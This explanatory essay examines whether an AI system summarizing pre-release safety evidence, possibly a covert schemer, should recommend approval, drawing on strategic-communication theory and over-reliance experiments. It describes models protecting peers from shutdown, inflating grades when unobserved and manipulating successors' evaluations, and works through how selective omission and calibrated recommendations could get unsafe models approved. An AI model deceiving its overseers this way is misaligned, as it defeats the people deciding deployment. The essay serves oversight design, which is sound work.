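# Does letting a possibly scheming AI summarizer recommend approval make unsafe deployment more likely?

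## The summarizer, the decision and the two competing claims

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its supervisors. A few senior people then make the deployment decision, which is whether to release the model, use it inside the company, delay it or withhold it. They work from a summary of this safety evidence. A *summarizer* is an AI system that writes such a summary.

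A summarizer can present only the findings, in an *evidence-only briefing*, or it can add a *verdict*, an explicit conclusion such as "approve" or "do not approve". A sound verdict would help a busy board. But the developer may not know whether the summarizer is honest, and a dishonest one that favors the new model could use its verdict to help get an unsafe model approved. There are serious arguments both for and against the claim that adding a verdict makes unsafe deployment more likely.

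### Why the decision rests on a summary

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, is about 210 pages long. Its *alignment assessment* covers whether the model pursues unintended goals or behaves deceptively. Staff generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for that part alone. Experts read hundreds of them and relied on AI models for much of the remaining review.

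So 210 pages is already the short version. Anthropic's separate *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than sixty pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings in one chapter alone. Even regular readers of these documents skip parts of them, as the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026) admits about a 319-page card.

Few people make the final call. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft the Risk Report and separate internal reviewers criticize it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report with the feedback, and those two make the ultimate determination on the risk assessment and on any deployment that follows from it. (Version 3.2 later let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, request outside reviews of Risk Reports, according to the version history that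 Anthropic (2026) keeps.)

At OpenAI, the briefing has come with a human recommendation. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can approve or reject. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, explains that these range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. The arrangement may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Still, a summarizer that writes "we recommend approval" would take over a role that people already fill.

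Even with unlimited reading time, decision-makers would need to use judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote of a later model that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". Working from the same published card, he accepted the company's conclusion on biological weapons, tentatively accepted the one on misalignment, and rejected the one on AI autonomy. A summarizer's verdict matters most when the data don't settle the decision.

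### Scheming, and why a schemer might favor another model

*Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend while appearing cooperative. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) defines it similarly, as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals and hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Ordinary errors, flattery and a habit of rounding up do not count, because scheming requires the summarizer to be working toward a goal and concealing it.

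Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines schemers more narrowly, as AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power "for themselves or other AIs later". That aim could give a summarizer a motive to recommend releasing a second model that shares its goals or would cooperate with it. The second model might well be the summarizer's own successor. Anthropic treats this as a risk to plan for. Its policy describes AI systems, used heavily inside AI companies, that could manipulate the training and deployment of their successors along with "the evidence used to assess their safety".

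A schemer that expects to be replaced by a successor with different goals has a reason to get that successor rejected instead of approved. That would also be a problem, but it would not put an unsafe model into use.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models will act on each other's behalf without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which eight models were told about their past interactions with another model and then given tasks that affected whether it would be shut down. All eight acted to protect it in some runs, for example by planting errors in their answers, and with cooperative peers the rate reached 99% in some cases. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes the behavior closest to a summarizer's job. An AI critic assigned to grade its peers sometimes graded accurately when it thought humans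 were watching and fudged the scores when it did not. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* calls this score inflation.

Saving a familiar peer from shutdown differs from lobbying for the release of a new model, and researchers designed these situations to elicit the behavior. Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception when it monitored Fable 5.1's internal use. It did find that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt attributes them to Claude, which could tilt a summary even if the summarizer isn't scheming. A developer's summarizer may therefore be scheming, and the developer can't reliably estimate how likely that is.

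### What a briefing contains

A summary can contain several kinds of content, which influence a reader in different ways. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated them in an experiment at Google DeepMind. An AI assistant helped people check whether a sentence was accurate, and the researchers could switch parts of its output on and off. A safety briefing contains the same parts.

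| Layer | In the fact-checking assistant of Jain and colleagues | In a safety briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search results or raw logs | Search queries, links and snippets | Full transcripts and score files |
| Selected evidence | Numbered verbatim quotations with links | The findings that reach the page |
| Reasoning | An explanation of how the evidence bears on each claim | Why a bad result matters, or why it does not |
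| Verdict | A label for each claim and for the whole sentence | "Approve" or "do not approve" |
| Stated confidence | Low, medium or high, with a rounded percentage | "90% confident" |

Explanations can influence the reader much as a verdict would. The sentence "the model deleted a log, but the test environment was faulty" gives the reader a conclusion about that result without recommending approval. An evidence-only briefing states no *overall* conclusion, but a developer who wants to exclude all conclusions has to check the explanations for them too.

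The confidence layer is also less informative than it seems, because a summarizer that writes "90% confident" may not have calculated that figure from repeated runs. Jain and colleagues calculated theirs by running the assistant fifty times on each sentence, discarding malformed outputs and counting what share of the rest agreed with the majority. These figures tracked accuracy fairly well.

Verdicts also differ in what they judge. "Approve" is a verdict on deployment, while "This assessment is fair" is a verdict on a document. Anthropic has already published verdicts of the second kind, written by Claude models about the company's own safety assessments. Either verdict can be favorable when the other is not, as when a fair document describes a dangerous model. A reviewer can test a verdict on a document by comparing the document with the company's existing internal records. Testing a verdict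 on deployment requires knowing how the model will behave in use and how much risk is acceptable, and the acceptable level of risk is partly a question of values. If a document concludes that risk is low and an AI system calls the document fair, a reader may mistake that for a recommendation to approve deployment.

### Forty test results on one page

A hypothetical example makes the choice concrete. A developer has forty test results on a new model. Thirty-seven are unremarkable and three are worrying:

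- In a simulated office, the model deleted a log that recorded its own mistake.
- It scored much lower on a test of weapons knowledge when the prompt mentioned that high scores would delay its release.
- It completed a forbidden side task in 9 of 50 trials without alerting the monitor.

A summarizer condenses the forty results to one page for a review board, with room for about a dozen of them. One version of the page ends with the words "recommend approval", and the other ends with the last finding. Suppose the model is unsafe, so that a decision to release it, or a verdict in favor of release, is a *false approval*.

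### Leverage

*Leverage* is the rise in the chance that an unsafe model wins approval when the briefing includes a verdict:

$$L = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{unsafe, evidence and verdict}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{unsafe, evidence only})$$

If 50 of 100 boards would approve the unsafe model after reading the page without the line, and 65 would after reading it with the line, leverage is 15 percentage points.

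The formula doesn't specify whether "evidence" means the same evidence in both terms. An experimenter can keep the page fixed and add or remove only the verdict in the last line, which isolates the verdict's effect on readers. Or the experimenter can tell the summarizer beforehand whether it may give a verdict, and let it choose its dozen results accordingly. The second experiment measures the effect of a rule allowing or forbidding verdicts, and its result can be very different from the first.

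To see how different, suppose the summarizer schemes and has two pages to choose from. The candid page includes all three worrying results. The other page includes only one of them. This is *selective omission*, which misleads the reader by leaving out relevant findings while every sentence stays true. The (invented) numbers of boards out of 100 that approve are:

| | No verdict | "Recommend approval" |
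|---|---|---|
| All three worrying results on the page | 35 | 55 |
| One of the three on the page | 50 | 65 |

With the page held fixed, the recommendation's leverage is 20 points on the candid page and 15 on the page that omits results. Now let the summarizer choose the page. Someone may compare it with the forty results and notice an omission, so suppose the summarizer omits results only if doing so gains more than 12 points. Without a recommendation, omitting gains 15 points, so it omits and 50 boards approve. With a recommendation, omitting would gain only 10, so it writes the candid page, recommends approval, and 55 boards approve. Leverage measured this way is 5 points, because the recommendation adds 20 and the switch to the candid page removes 15.

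The effect can even change sign. If the right-hand column is changed to 45 and 55, the line still raises approvals on either page, by 10 points and by 5. But the summarizer again omits information only when it can't give a verdict, so banning verdicts yields 50 false approvals and permitting them yields 45. Someone relying on an experiment with fixed pages would choose the ban, even though it produces more false approvals. These examples don't show which case is realistic, but they do show that a result from one kind of experiment can't simply be substituted for a result from the other.

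Leverage also depends on who is writing. Faced with the same unsafe model, an honest and competent summarizer would write "do not approve", and its leverage would be negative. If the summarizer schemes with probability $p$, the leverage the developer should expect is

$$p\,L_{\text{scheming}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{honest}}$$

If a recommendation from a scheming summarizer raises the chance of approving an unsafe AI by 20 percentage points, and one from an honest summarizer lowers it by the same amount, then allowing recommendations increases false approvals only when the summarizer is more likely than not to be scheming.

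### The two claims

According to the *leverage claim*, a verdict gives a scheming summarizer influence that the evidence alone would not. The board cannot read the forty results, let alone the transcripts behind them, but it can weigh the dozen findings on the page, three of which may make it hesitate. By recommending approval, the summarizer also gives the board an overall judgment of those findings. In close cases, no fact on the page contradicts that judgment, so the summarizer can influence the board without falsifying anything.

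The board also might not notice the recommendation's influence. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that was randomly assigned to favor one of two defensible options. The analysts mostly sided with the agent, and few named it as a reason afterward. Jain and colleagues found that labels with explanations or confidence scores led to *over-reliance*, meaning that people did worse with the AI's help than without it when the AI was wrong. Someone who accepts the leverage claim would remove the recommendation from the summary and make the board reach its own conclusion.

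The *audit claim* is that a verdict gives auditors something to check. Without one, a scheming summarizer still picks twelve results out of forty, orders them and words them. It can leave out the deleted log and say there was no room, without writing a false sentence in the summary. "Recommend approval" is a definite statement that someone can show to be wrong. Auditors can compare it with the summarizer's own findings or with what happens after release. They can give the summarizer a model they already know to be unsafe and see what it recommends. They can also give the forty results to *independent reviewers*, people or AI systems that judge the same evidence without seeing the summarizer's verdict. If four of five reviewers answer "do not approve" and the summarizer recommends approval, the board can ask why before it votes.

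The strongest form of the audit claim is that making the summarizer give a verdict not only helps auditors but also reduces unsafe deployments, because a schemer that recommends approval too often will be caught, and one that fears being caught has to recommend honestly. On this argument, a ban on verdicts would lead the schemer to exert the same influence through its choice of findings, where the board is much less likely to notice it.

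## What the theory of strategic communication predicts

Economists have studied biased advice since the early 1980s. In their theories, a *sender* who knows the facts advises a *receiver* who has to act, and the two may want different things. In a deployment decision, the summarizer is the sender and the board is the receiver. Frechette (2017) sorts the main theories by whether the receiver can verify the sender's report and by whether the sender can commit in advance to a way of reporting.

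All of these models assume a rational receiver, which takes the sender's motives into account and revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Real boards are less rational than this. The assumption is still useful, because if a verdict can influence even a perfectly rational board, training the board to think more carefully won't remove that influence.

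Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are safe, and that the board knows this proportion but not which models are safe. It approves a model if it thinks the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a briefing, it would approve none.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. A bare "we recommend approval" is cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard theory.

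If a summarizer wants approval whatever the new model is like, and a rational board knows this, the summarizer's recommendation does not affect the board's decision. If writing "approve" made approval any more likely, the summarizer would write it about all 100 models. The board would then learn nothing from the word and would keep rejecting every model.

A schemer might instead want approval only for models that share its goals. If those are the unsafe models, a recommendation to approve would be evidence that the model is unsafe, and a board that understood this would do the opposite of what the summarizer recommended. The summarizer would anticipate this and change its recommendations, so they would again carry no information.

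Crawford and Sobel were mostly interested in senders whose interests partly overlap with the receiver's. They proved that such a sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, closer interests allow more informative messages. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

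For example, let a model's safety be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The board wants the breadth of release to match that number, and the summarizer wants it 0.1 broader. If the board believed exact scores, the summarizer would add 0.1 to each, so the board can't believe them. But the summarizer can credibly report whether safety is above or below 0.3. The board then chooses a breadth of 0.65 or 0.15, the average safety in each interval. When safety is exactly 0.3, the summarizer wants a breadth of 0.4, halfway between those two, so it has no reason to misreport in either direction. If the summarizer wanted a release at least 0.25 broader than the board did, even this two-way report would not be credible.

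A mildly biased summarizer can still give a useful coarse verdict, even though its precise scores would be useless. If a schemer wants approval in every case, its coarse verdict is useless too.

### Verifiable disclosure

Someone can check test results by opening the score file, so they are not cheap talk. In the models from two 1981 papers, senders can withhold facts but can't misstate them.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside but knows the seller has counted. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Hiding the number gains the seller nothing, so the seller reveals it. *Good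 News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" toward anything withheld, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Now suppose that every unsafe model produces at least one worrying test result and no safe model does. If the board has a list of the forty tests and can read all the results, it will treat a missing result as a bad one, so the summarizer will gain nothing by omitting any. The board will approve all 30 safe models and reject every unsafe one, and a verdict from the summarizer will add no information.

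This depends on the board knowing which tests the developer ran. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the number of data items uncertain but doesn't explore that case. In the deployment example, if the summarizer can drop worrying results without the board noticing, it will give every model a clean page. A trusting board would then approve all 100 models, while a rational board would learn nothing from clean pages and reject all 100, including the 30 safe ones.

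The board also needs time to read everything. In a second version of Milgrom's theory, the buyer can absorb only some of the data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favorable items that fit, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item reported. With forty results and room for twelve, the summarizer would report the twelve best, and the board could infer only that the other twenty-eight were no better than the twelfth. It could not tell whether the model had three worrying results or none. This can happen even if the board has the full list of tests, as long as it reads only the summary.

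Grossman also discusses claims that are too vague to verify, such as a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "This model is safe enough to release" is vague in the same way. He shows that when buyers can't verify quality itself, a warranty can replace a factual claim. The seller promises to compensate the buyer if the product breaks down, and buyers infer that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has something to hide.

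A verdict could work like a warranty if the developer tied it to something observable, such as a serious incident within six months of release, and if the summarizer lost something when that happened. This is probably the best theoretical support for the audit claim. But a seller who honors a warranty loses money, and it isn't clear what a scheming summarizer would lose. If its only goal is to get this one model released, the threat of retiring the summarizer afterward may not deter it.

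A briefing with findings and a verdict mixes the two kinds of message. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models senders who can use both cheap talk and messages that carry a penalty if falsified. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the model's predictions converge on those for pure cheap talk. The findings are therefore better than the verdict only to the extent that someone would catch a false finding.

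### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender can also commit to a rule, chosen before it learns the facts, for how its messages will depend on them. The receiver knows the rule and knows that the sender will stick to it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report its outcome to a judge. Although only 30% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can get a fully rational judge to convict 60% of all defendants.

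The same arithmetic applies to deployment. The summarizer commits to writing "approve" for every safe model and for 3/7 of the unsafe ones. That makes 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. When the board reads "approve", it calculates

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{“approve”}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

This just meets its bar, so it approves. Sixty models pass, and half of them are unsafe.

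The board knows that half of the models it approves are unsafe and that every model marked "do not approve" is unsafe, so it has not been deceived. But it gains nothing from the recommendations, because it makes the right decision on 70 models out of 100, the same number it would get right by rejecting everything.

A 50% bar is very low for a decision about safety. If the board insists on 90%, the summarizer can recommend only 1 in 21 of the unsafe models, or the board will stop following its advice. Then 33.3 models out of 100 pass, of which 3.3 are unsafe. In general, if a share $\mu$ of models is safe and the board's bar is a higher number $t$, the summarizer can get a share $\mu/t$ approved, and the share of all models that are false approvals is

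$$\frac{\mu(1-t)}{t}$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as a sender in any other kind of communication, so these figures are upper limits. If a board with a 90% bar approves more than 33.3% of models, it isn't updating its beliefs correctly or isn't applying its bar.

| What the board and the summarizer can do | Models approved, of 100 | Unsafe models among them |
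|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap talk from a summarizer known to want approval | 0 | 0 |
| Verifiable results; the board can detect omissions | 30 | 0 |
| Verifiable results; the board can't detect omissions | 0 | 0 |
| Committed summarizer, 50% bar | 60 | 30 |
| Committed summarizer, 90% bar | 33.3 | 3.3 |

(The first four rows use the 50% bar. They would be the same at 90%.)

An extra check by the board may not help as much as a higher bar, because a summarizer that anticipates the check can recommend more unsafe models. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their judge, who is exactly undecided when she convicts, would benefit from even a small amount of further information. Suppose the board runs its own test, which catches 20% of unsafe models and never flags a safe one. If the summarizer doesn't know about the test, the test catches 6 of the 30 unsafe models that would have passed.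 If the summarizer does know, it recommends 37.5 unsafe models instead of 30, the test catches 7.5 of them, and 30 still get through. At a 50% bar, a test that the summarizer anticipates has to catch more than 4/7 of unsafe models to reduce false approvals at all.

### Why recommendations and evidence can be equivalent

Kamenica and Gentzkow's first proposition, the result most relevant to verdicts, is that a sender can achieve as much just by recommending actions as it can with any set of signals.

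To prove this, we can sort every full briefing the summarizer might write into two piles, one for those that would lead the board to approve and one for those that would lead it to reject. We then replace each briefing in the first pile with the single word "approve" and each one in the second with "do not approve". Approving was the board's best choice after every briefing in the first pile, so it is still the best choice when the board knows only that the briefing came from that pile. The same reasoning applies to rejecting, so the board makes the same decision about each model as before.

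The equivalence can also run in the other direction. Suppose verdicts are banned, and again that all unsafe models produce worrying results and no safe ones do. The committed summarizer now reports those results for 40 of the unsafe models and omits them for the other 30. The board sees 60 pages with no worrying results and approves those 60 models, half of them unsafe, just as it did with the verdict. So the leverage of a verdict is zero when the board is fully rational and a committed summarizer chooses its evidence freely.

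That supports part of the audit claim, that a summarizer banned from giving verdicts would exert the same influence through its choice of findings. It doesn't show that this influence is harmless, because the 30 false approvals happen whether or not verdicts are allowed.

The argument applies to a board as well as to a single decision-maker if every member reads the same summary. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that their method doesn't extend easily to receivers who care about each other's choices and get private messages. Bergemann and Morris survey the wider theory, which covers both persuasion and communication in games, in *Information Design*. That theory would cover a summarizer that briefed each board member separately.

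### When the board doesn't know the summarizer's motives

A developer that knew its summarizer was scheming would presumably stop using it, so the more realistic case is a board that thinks the summarizer is a schemer with probability $p$. Suppose a schemer always writes "approve", and an honest summarizer gives the right verdict with probability $a$, based on material the board hasn't read.

The strength of a verdict as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it appears when the model is safe than when it is unsafe. For "approve" this is

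$$\frac{(1-p)\,a + p}{(1-p)(1-a) + p}$$

The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below $p$, so the ratio can't exceed $1/p$. If the chance of scheming is 10%, a recommendation to approve can multiply the odds of safety by at most 10, however accurate an honest summarizer would be.

| Chance of scheming ($p$) | Likelihood ratio of "approve" when $a = 0.95$ | Board's belief that the model is safe, starting from 30% |
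|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 55% |

Even with a 30% chance that the summarizer is scheming, its recommendation is credible enough to get the model past a 50% bar. None of these verdicts would get it past a 90% bar, which requires a likelihood ratio of 21. The chance of scheming would have to be below about 4.8% to reach that ratio, even if the summarizer never makes mistakes when it is honest.

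The other verdict doesn't suffer in the same way. Only an honest summarizer ever writes "do not approve", so its likelihood ratio is $(1-a)/a$, or 1 to 19 here, whatever $p$ is. A board that distrusts its summarizer should discount its approvals heavily and take its rejections at full strength. (This would fail for the schemer that wants to block its own replacement.)

Whether the verdict raises or lowers false approvals depends on whether the board would have approved without it. Suppose $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.95$ and the bar for approval is 50%. If the findings alone leave the board 30% confident that the model is safe, it would reject without a verdict. With a verdict, it approves 33.5% of unsafe models, so leverage is 33.5 percentage points. If the findings leave it 60% confident, it would approve every such model without a verdict. With a verdict, it still approves when the verdict is "approve"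 but rejects the unsafe models that an honest summarizer catches, so leverage is minus 66.5 points.

In the first of these cases, the board still makes better decisions overall, getting about 75 out of 100 models right with the verdict and 70 without it. It makes more false approvals but lets most of the safe models through, which makes sense only if it considers false approvals and false rejections equally bad. A board that considers false approvals much worse should have a higher bar, and with a bar of 90% it would ignore this summarizer's "approve".

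### Which failed assumptions give a verdict leverage

**Commitment.** Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, where reputation matters, or where researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients. An AI summarizer's rule for making recommendations is in some ways easier to learn in advance than a human adviser's. A developer can run the summarizer on hundreds of old cases and count how often it recommends approving unsafe models. If it behaves the same way on the real case, the board knows its rule. But a schemer that recognizes tests would behave differently when the decision is real.

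Frechette describes an experiment that varies how strongly the sender is committed. The sender picks a rule, then learns the facts and may secretly revise the message. The receiver gets the original message with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the revised one. In the deployment example, a summarizer free to revise would always write "approve". It can offset this later dishonesty by committing to a stricter rule, so it can still get 60 models past a 50% bar as long as $\rho$ is at least 4/7, or about 57%. To get anything past a 90% bar, it needs $\rho$ to be at least 20/21, or about 95%. So if the board understands the situation, weaker commitment makes a verdict less persuasive and can't give the summarizer extra leverage.

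Verdicts and evidence are equivalent only if the summarizer can shape the evidence as it likes. If the developer requires every briefing to include all the worrying results, and a script checks that it does, the summarizer can no longer signal approval by omitting them. Suppose this evidence leaves the board 30% confident that deployment is safe. An evidence-only briefing then ends in rejection, while "recommend approval" from a summarizer with a 30% chance of scheming raises the board's confidence to 55%. A verdict therefore has the most influence when the developer already controls the evidence well. The case for leaving out the verdict is also strongest then, because the summarizer has less room to get the same effect another way.

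**A known strategy.** A rational board can make serious mistakes if it misjudges $p$, the chance that the summarizer is scheming. Suppose it believes that $p$ is 2% and that an honest summarizer is right 99% of the time. When it reads "approve", its confidence that the model is safe rises from 30% to 93%, enough to approve even if it requires 90%. If $p$ is really 30%, only 58% of the models it approves are safe. It approves about 31% of unsafe models, when it expected to approve about 3%.

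Misplaced trust affects evidence-only briefings too, because a board that wrongly believes the summarizer is candid will be too reassured by a page that reports no problems. When the findings are mixed and the board relies on the summarizer to weigh them, misplaced trust also gives the verdict more influence.

**Correct updating.** A verdict based only on the findings printed above it adds no information, because the board could have worked it out from those findings. But the board can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the findings double the odds that a model is safe, raising the board's estimate from 30% to 46%, just short of the 50% it requires for approval. If the board then treats the summarizer's "approve" as independent evidence of the same strength, its estimate rises to 63% and it approves. The recommendation changes the decision only because the board double-counts,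 and this would happen even if the summarizer were honest. Whether people make such mistakes is a question for experiments.

A board that could read and weigh all forty results would have little use for a verdict. With only twelve results on the page, an honest verdict can carry information about the other twenty-eight, so it is rational for the board to give it some weight. A scheming summarizer benefits from that weight. This is a problem for the developer because verdicts are most useful, and most exploitable, when the board can't see everything the summarizer has seen.

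### What a second adviser adds

An obvious response to a biased expert is to consult a second one. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They find that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

These experts have some interest in the decision fitting the facts. An adviser that always wants rejection, by contrast, would write "do not approve" about all 100 models, so its verdict would be as uninformative as that of an adviser that always wants approval. Its findings can still be valuable, because if it is given the forty results and its own half page, it will include the three worrying ones.

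*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) gives a more optimistic result. When the facts have more than one dimension, a receiver with several senders can typically learn the whole truth from cheap talk alone, however far the senders' ideal outcomes are from the receiver's. Whether this is possible depends on which small departures from the receiver's ideal each sender would welcome.

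Suppose a board has to decide how widely to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. One adviser wants a wider release than the facts justify but agrees with the board about safeguards. A second wants weaker safeguards but agrees with the board about release. If the board asks the first adviser only about safeguards and the second only about release, neither gains by lying. This method fails if both advisers' biases lie along the same line, because then there is no separate question that each would answer honestly.

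Two copies of one summarizer would therefore be a poor pair of advisers for a developer, because they would probably share the same bias. If they scheme together, the $1/p$ limit applies to their joint recommendation just as it does to one copy's. The form of the verdict also seems to matter, because a board that asks each adviser only whether to approve reduces every question to one dimension and so can't use Battaglini's method.

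The board would also need to know the direction of each adviser's bias. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies a receiver who is unsure of both the direction and the size of the senders' biases and can choose only from a limited set of policies. Full revelation is still possible in some of these cases, depending on how the possible biases relate to the limits on the receiver's choices. A developer that can't tell whether its summarizer is scheming will also struggle to identify the goal of any scheming, so it can't simply assign each AI adviser the question on which that adviser has no reason to lie.

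## Experiments that show or withhold the AI's verdict

In theory, how well a rational board uses a verdict depends on what it believes about the summarizer. Real readers may also count the same evidence twice, defer to a confident tone or ignore advice they dislike, and it takes experiments to measure how often. Several research groups have given an AI's verdict to some people, withheld it from others doing the same task, and compared their mistakes. The participants checked facts, handled emergency calls or treated simulated patients. None decided whether to deploy an AI model, so the results bear on the leverage claim only by analogy.

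### Measuring over-reliance

The simplest measure is how often people follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls this "detrimental adherence" and calls rejecting wrong advice "corrective override".

Counting people's mistakes on items the AI got wrong can overstate the AI's influence, because those items are often hard for people too. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. On the items that the AI labeled wrongly, professional tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time without the label and 66.0% of the time with it. The label therefore accounts for only about 14 of the 66 percentage points.

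Jain and colleagues compare people with an unaided group for this reason. Written as a formula, their measure of over-reliance is

$$O = P(\text{person wrong} \mid \text{AI wrong, with help}) - P(\text{person wrong} \mid \text{AI wrong, no help})$$

A scheming summarizer that recommends an unsafe model is an AI giving wrong advice. Its leverage is the difference between $O$ for evidence with a verdict and $O$ for evidence alone, because the unaided error rate cancels out. An experiment can measure this leverage only if it includes both conditions, and several of the best-known studies lack one of them.

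### Ten versions of a fact-checking task

The most detailed experiment, by Jain and colleagues, used sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot. One group of online raters checked the sentences without help, and nine other groups saw different parts of an AI assistant's output. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged only 60.5% of them correctly, which is worse than people did unaided, so these sentences resemble the close cases in which a verdict matters most.

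Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 67.3% unaided to 73.3%. A difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if the quotations had no effect (p = 0.023). (The unaided score is 69.3% in one figure caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix, and 67.3% also fits the breakdown below.) None of the other eight kinds of help produced a statistically significant improvement over working alone.

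| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from that group's overall accuracy, 69.8%, and the share of sentences the AI got right.)

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but raters did much worse than they would have alone on the sentences it misjudged. This happened even though the raters had read several warnings that the AI could mislead them, and the verdict carried a note that it could be incorrect.

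The last two rows differ in more than the verdict, because the fuller version also explains how the evidence bears on each claim. A better comparison for the fuller version is one with the same reasoning but no verdicts. On sentences the AI misjudged, reasoning without verdicts lowered the log-odds of a right answer by at most 0.343 compared with working alone, and reasoning with verdicts lowered them by 0.768. Raters got roughly 43% to 47% of these sentences wrong without the verdicts and about 55% wrong with them, so the verdicts seem to have added around ten points of error.

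This is probably the study's best estimate of anything like leverage, but it is rough. The paper doesn't directly test the difference between those two versions, and the verdicts covered each claim in a sentence as well as the whole sentence. No group saw the quotations with an overall verdict and no reasoning, which is the version most like a page of findings that ends in "recommend approval".

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for getting 80% right. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning with its verdicts still did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI misjudged. The gap was, if anything, larger than among raters not offered the bonus.

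In another condition, raters saw two full write-ups of each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These opposed verdicts caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help when the assistant was right either, and accuracy was the lowest of all ten groups at 64.9%. The assistant had no training in arguing both sides, and this version had twice as much text as the next longest, so many raters may have ignored it. (Other debate experiments belong with the procedures for opposing a verdict.)

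The researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence scores, scored 70.0%, significantly below the unaided group (p = 0.004), so practice had not taught them to disregard an assistant that was less accurate than they were. The same output without confidence scores had no significant effect.

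### A verdict with no reasons

Showing the overall verdict alone caused no statistically significant over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't establish that bare verdicts are harmless. The paper reports this condition together with the ones that had no verdict, and the lowest p-value in that group was about 0.054, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The largest drop in the group was 0.343 in log-odds, while a verdict with a confidence score produced a significant drop of 0.356. The experiment can't really distinguish between effects that close together.

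Chen and colleagues did find harm from a bare label. Their participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel, and each of them worked with five versions of the task. The table shows how often they were wrong on items where the AI was wrong:

| | No AI | Label only | Label and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Online panel | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% |

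The label changed participants' answers even though they could read the tutor's entire message, which the AI had judged, and the label had no hidden evidence to summarize.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the stronger effect. The AI in the tutoring study was right on 80% of items, and the researchers made its first five answers correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. Participants spent only six or seven seconds per item when they saw only a label. The raters at Google DeepMind did online research, and their assistant was often wrong on the sentences in question.

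The tutoring participants' reliance on the labels was also arguably reasonable. Someone who copied every label would have been right 80% of the time, and neither tutors nor the online panel averaged more than 77% in any version. Measured over-reliance can therefore come from sensibly trusting a source that is usually right. A scheming summarizer with a good record on routine cases would benefit from the same trust.

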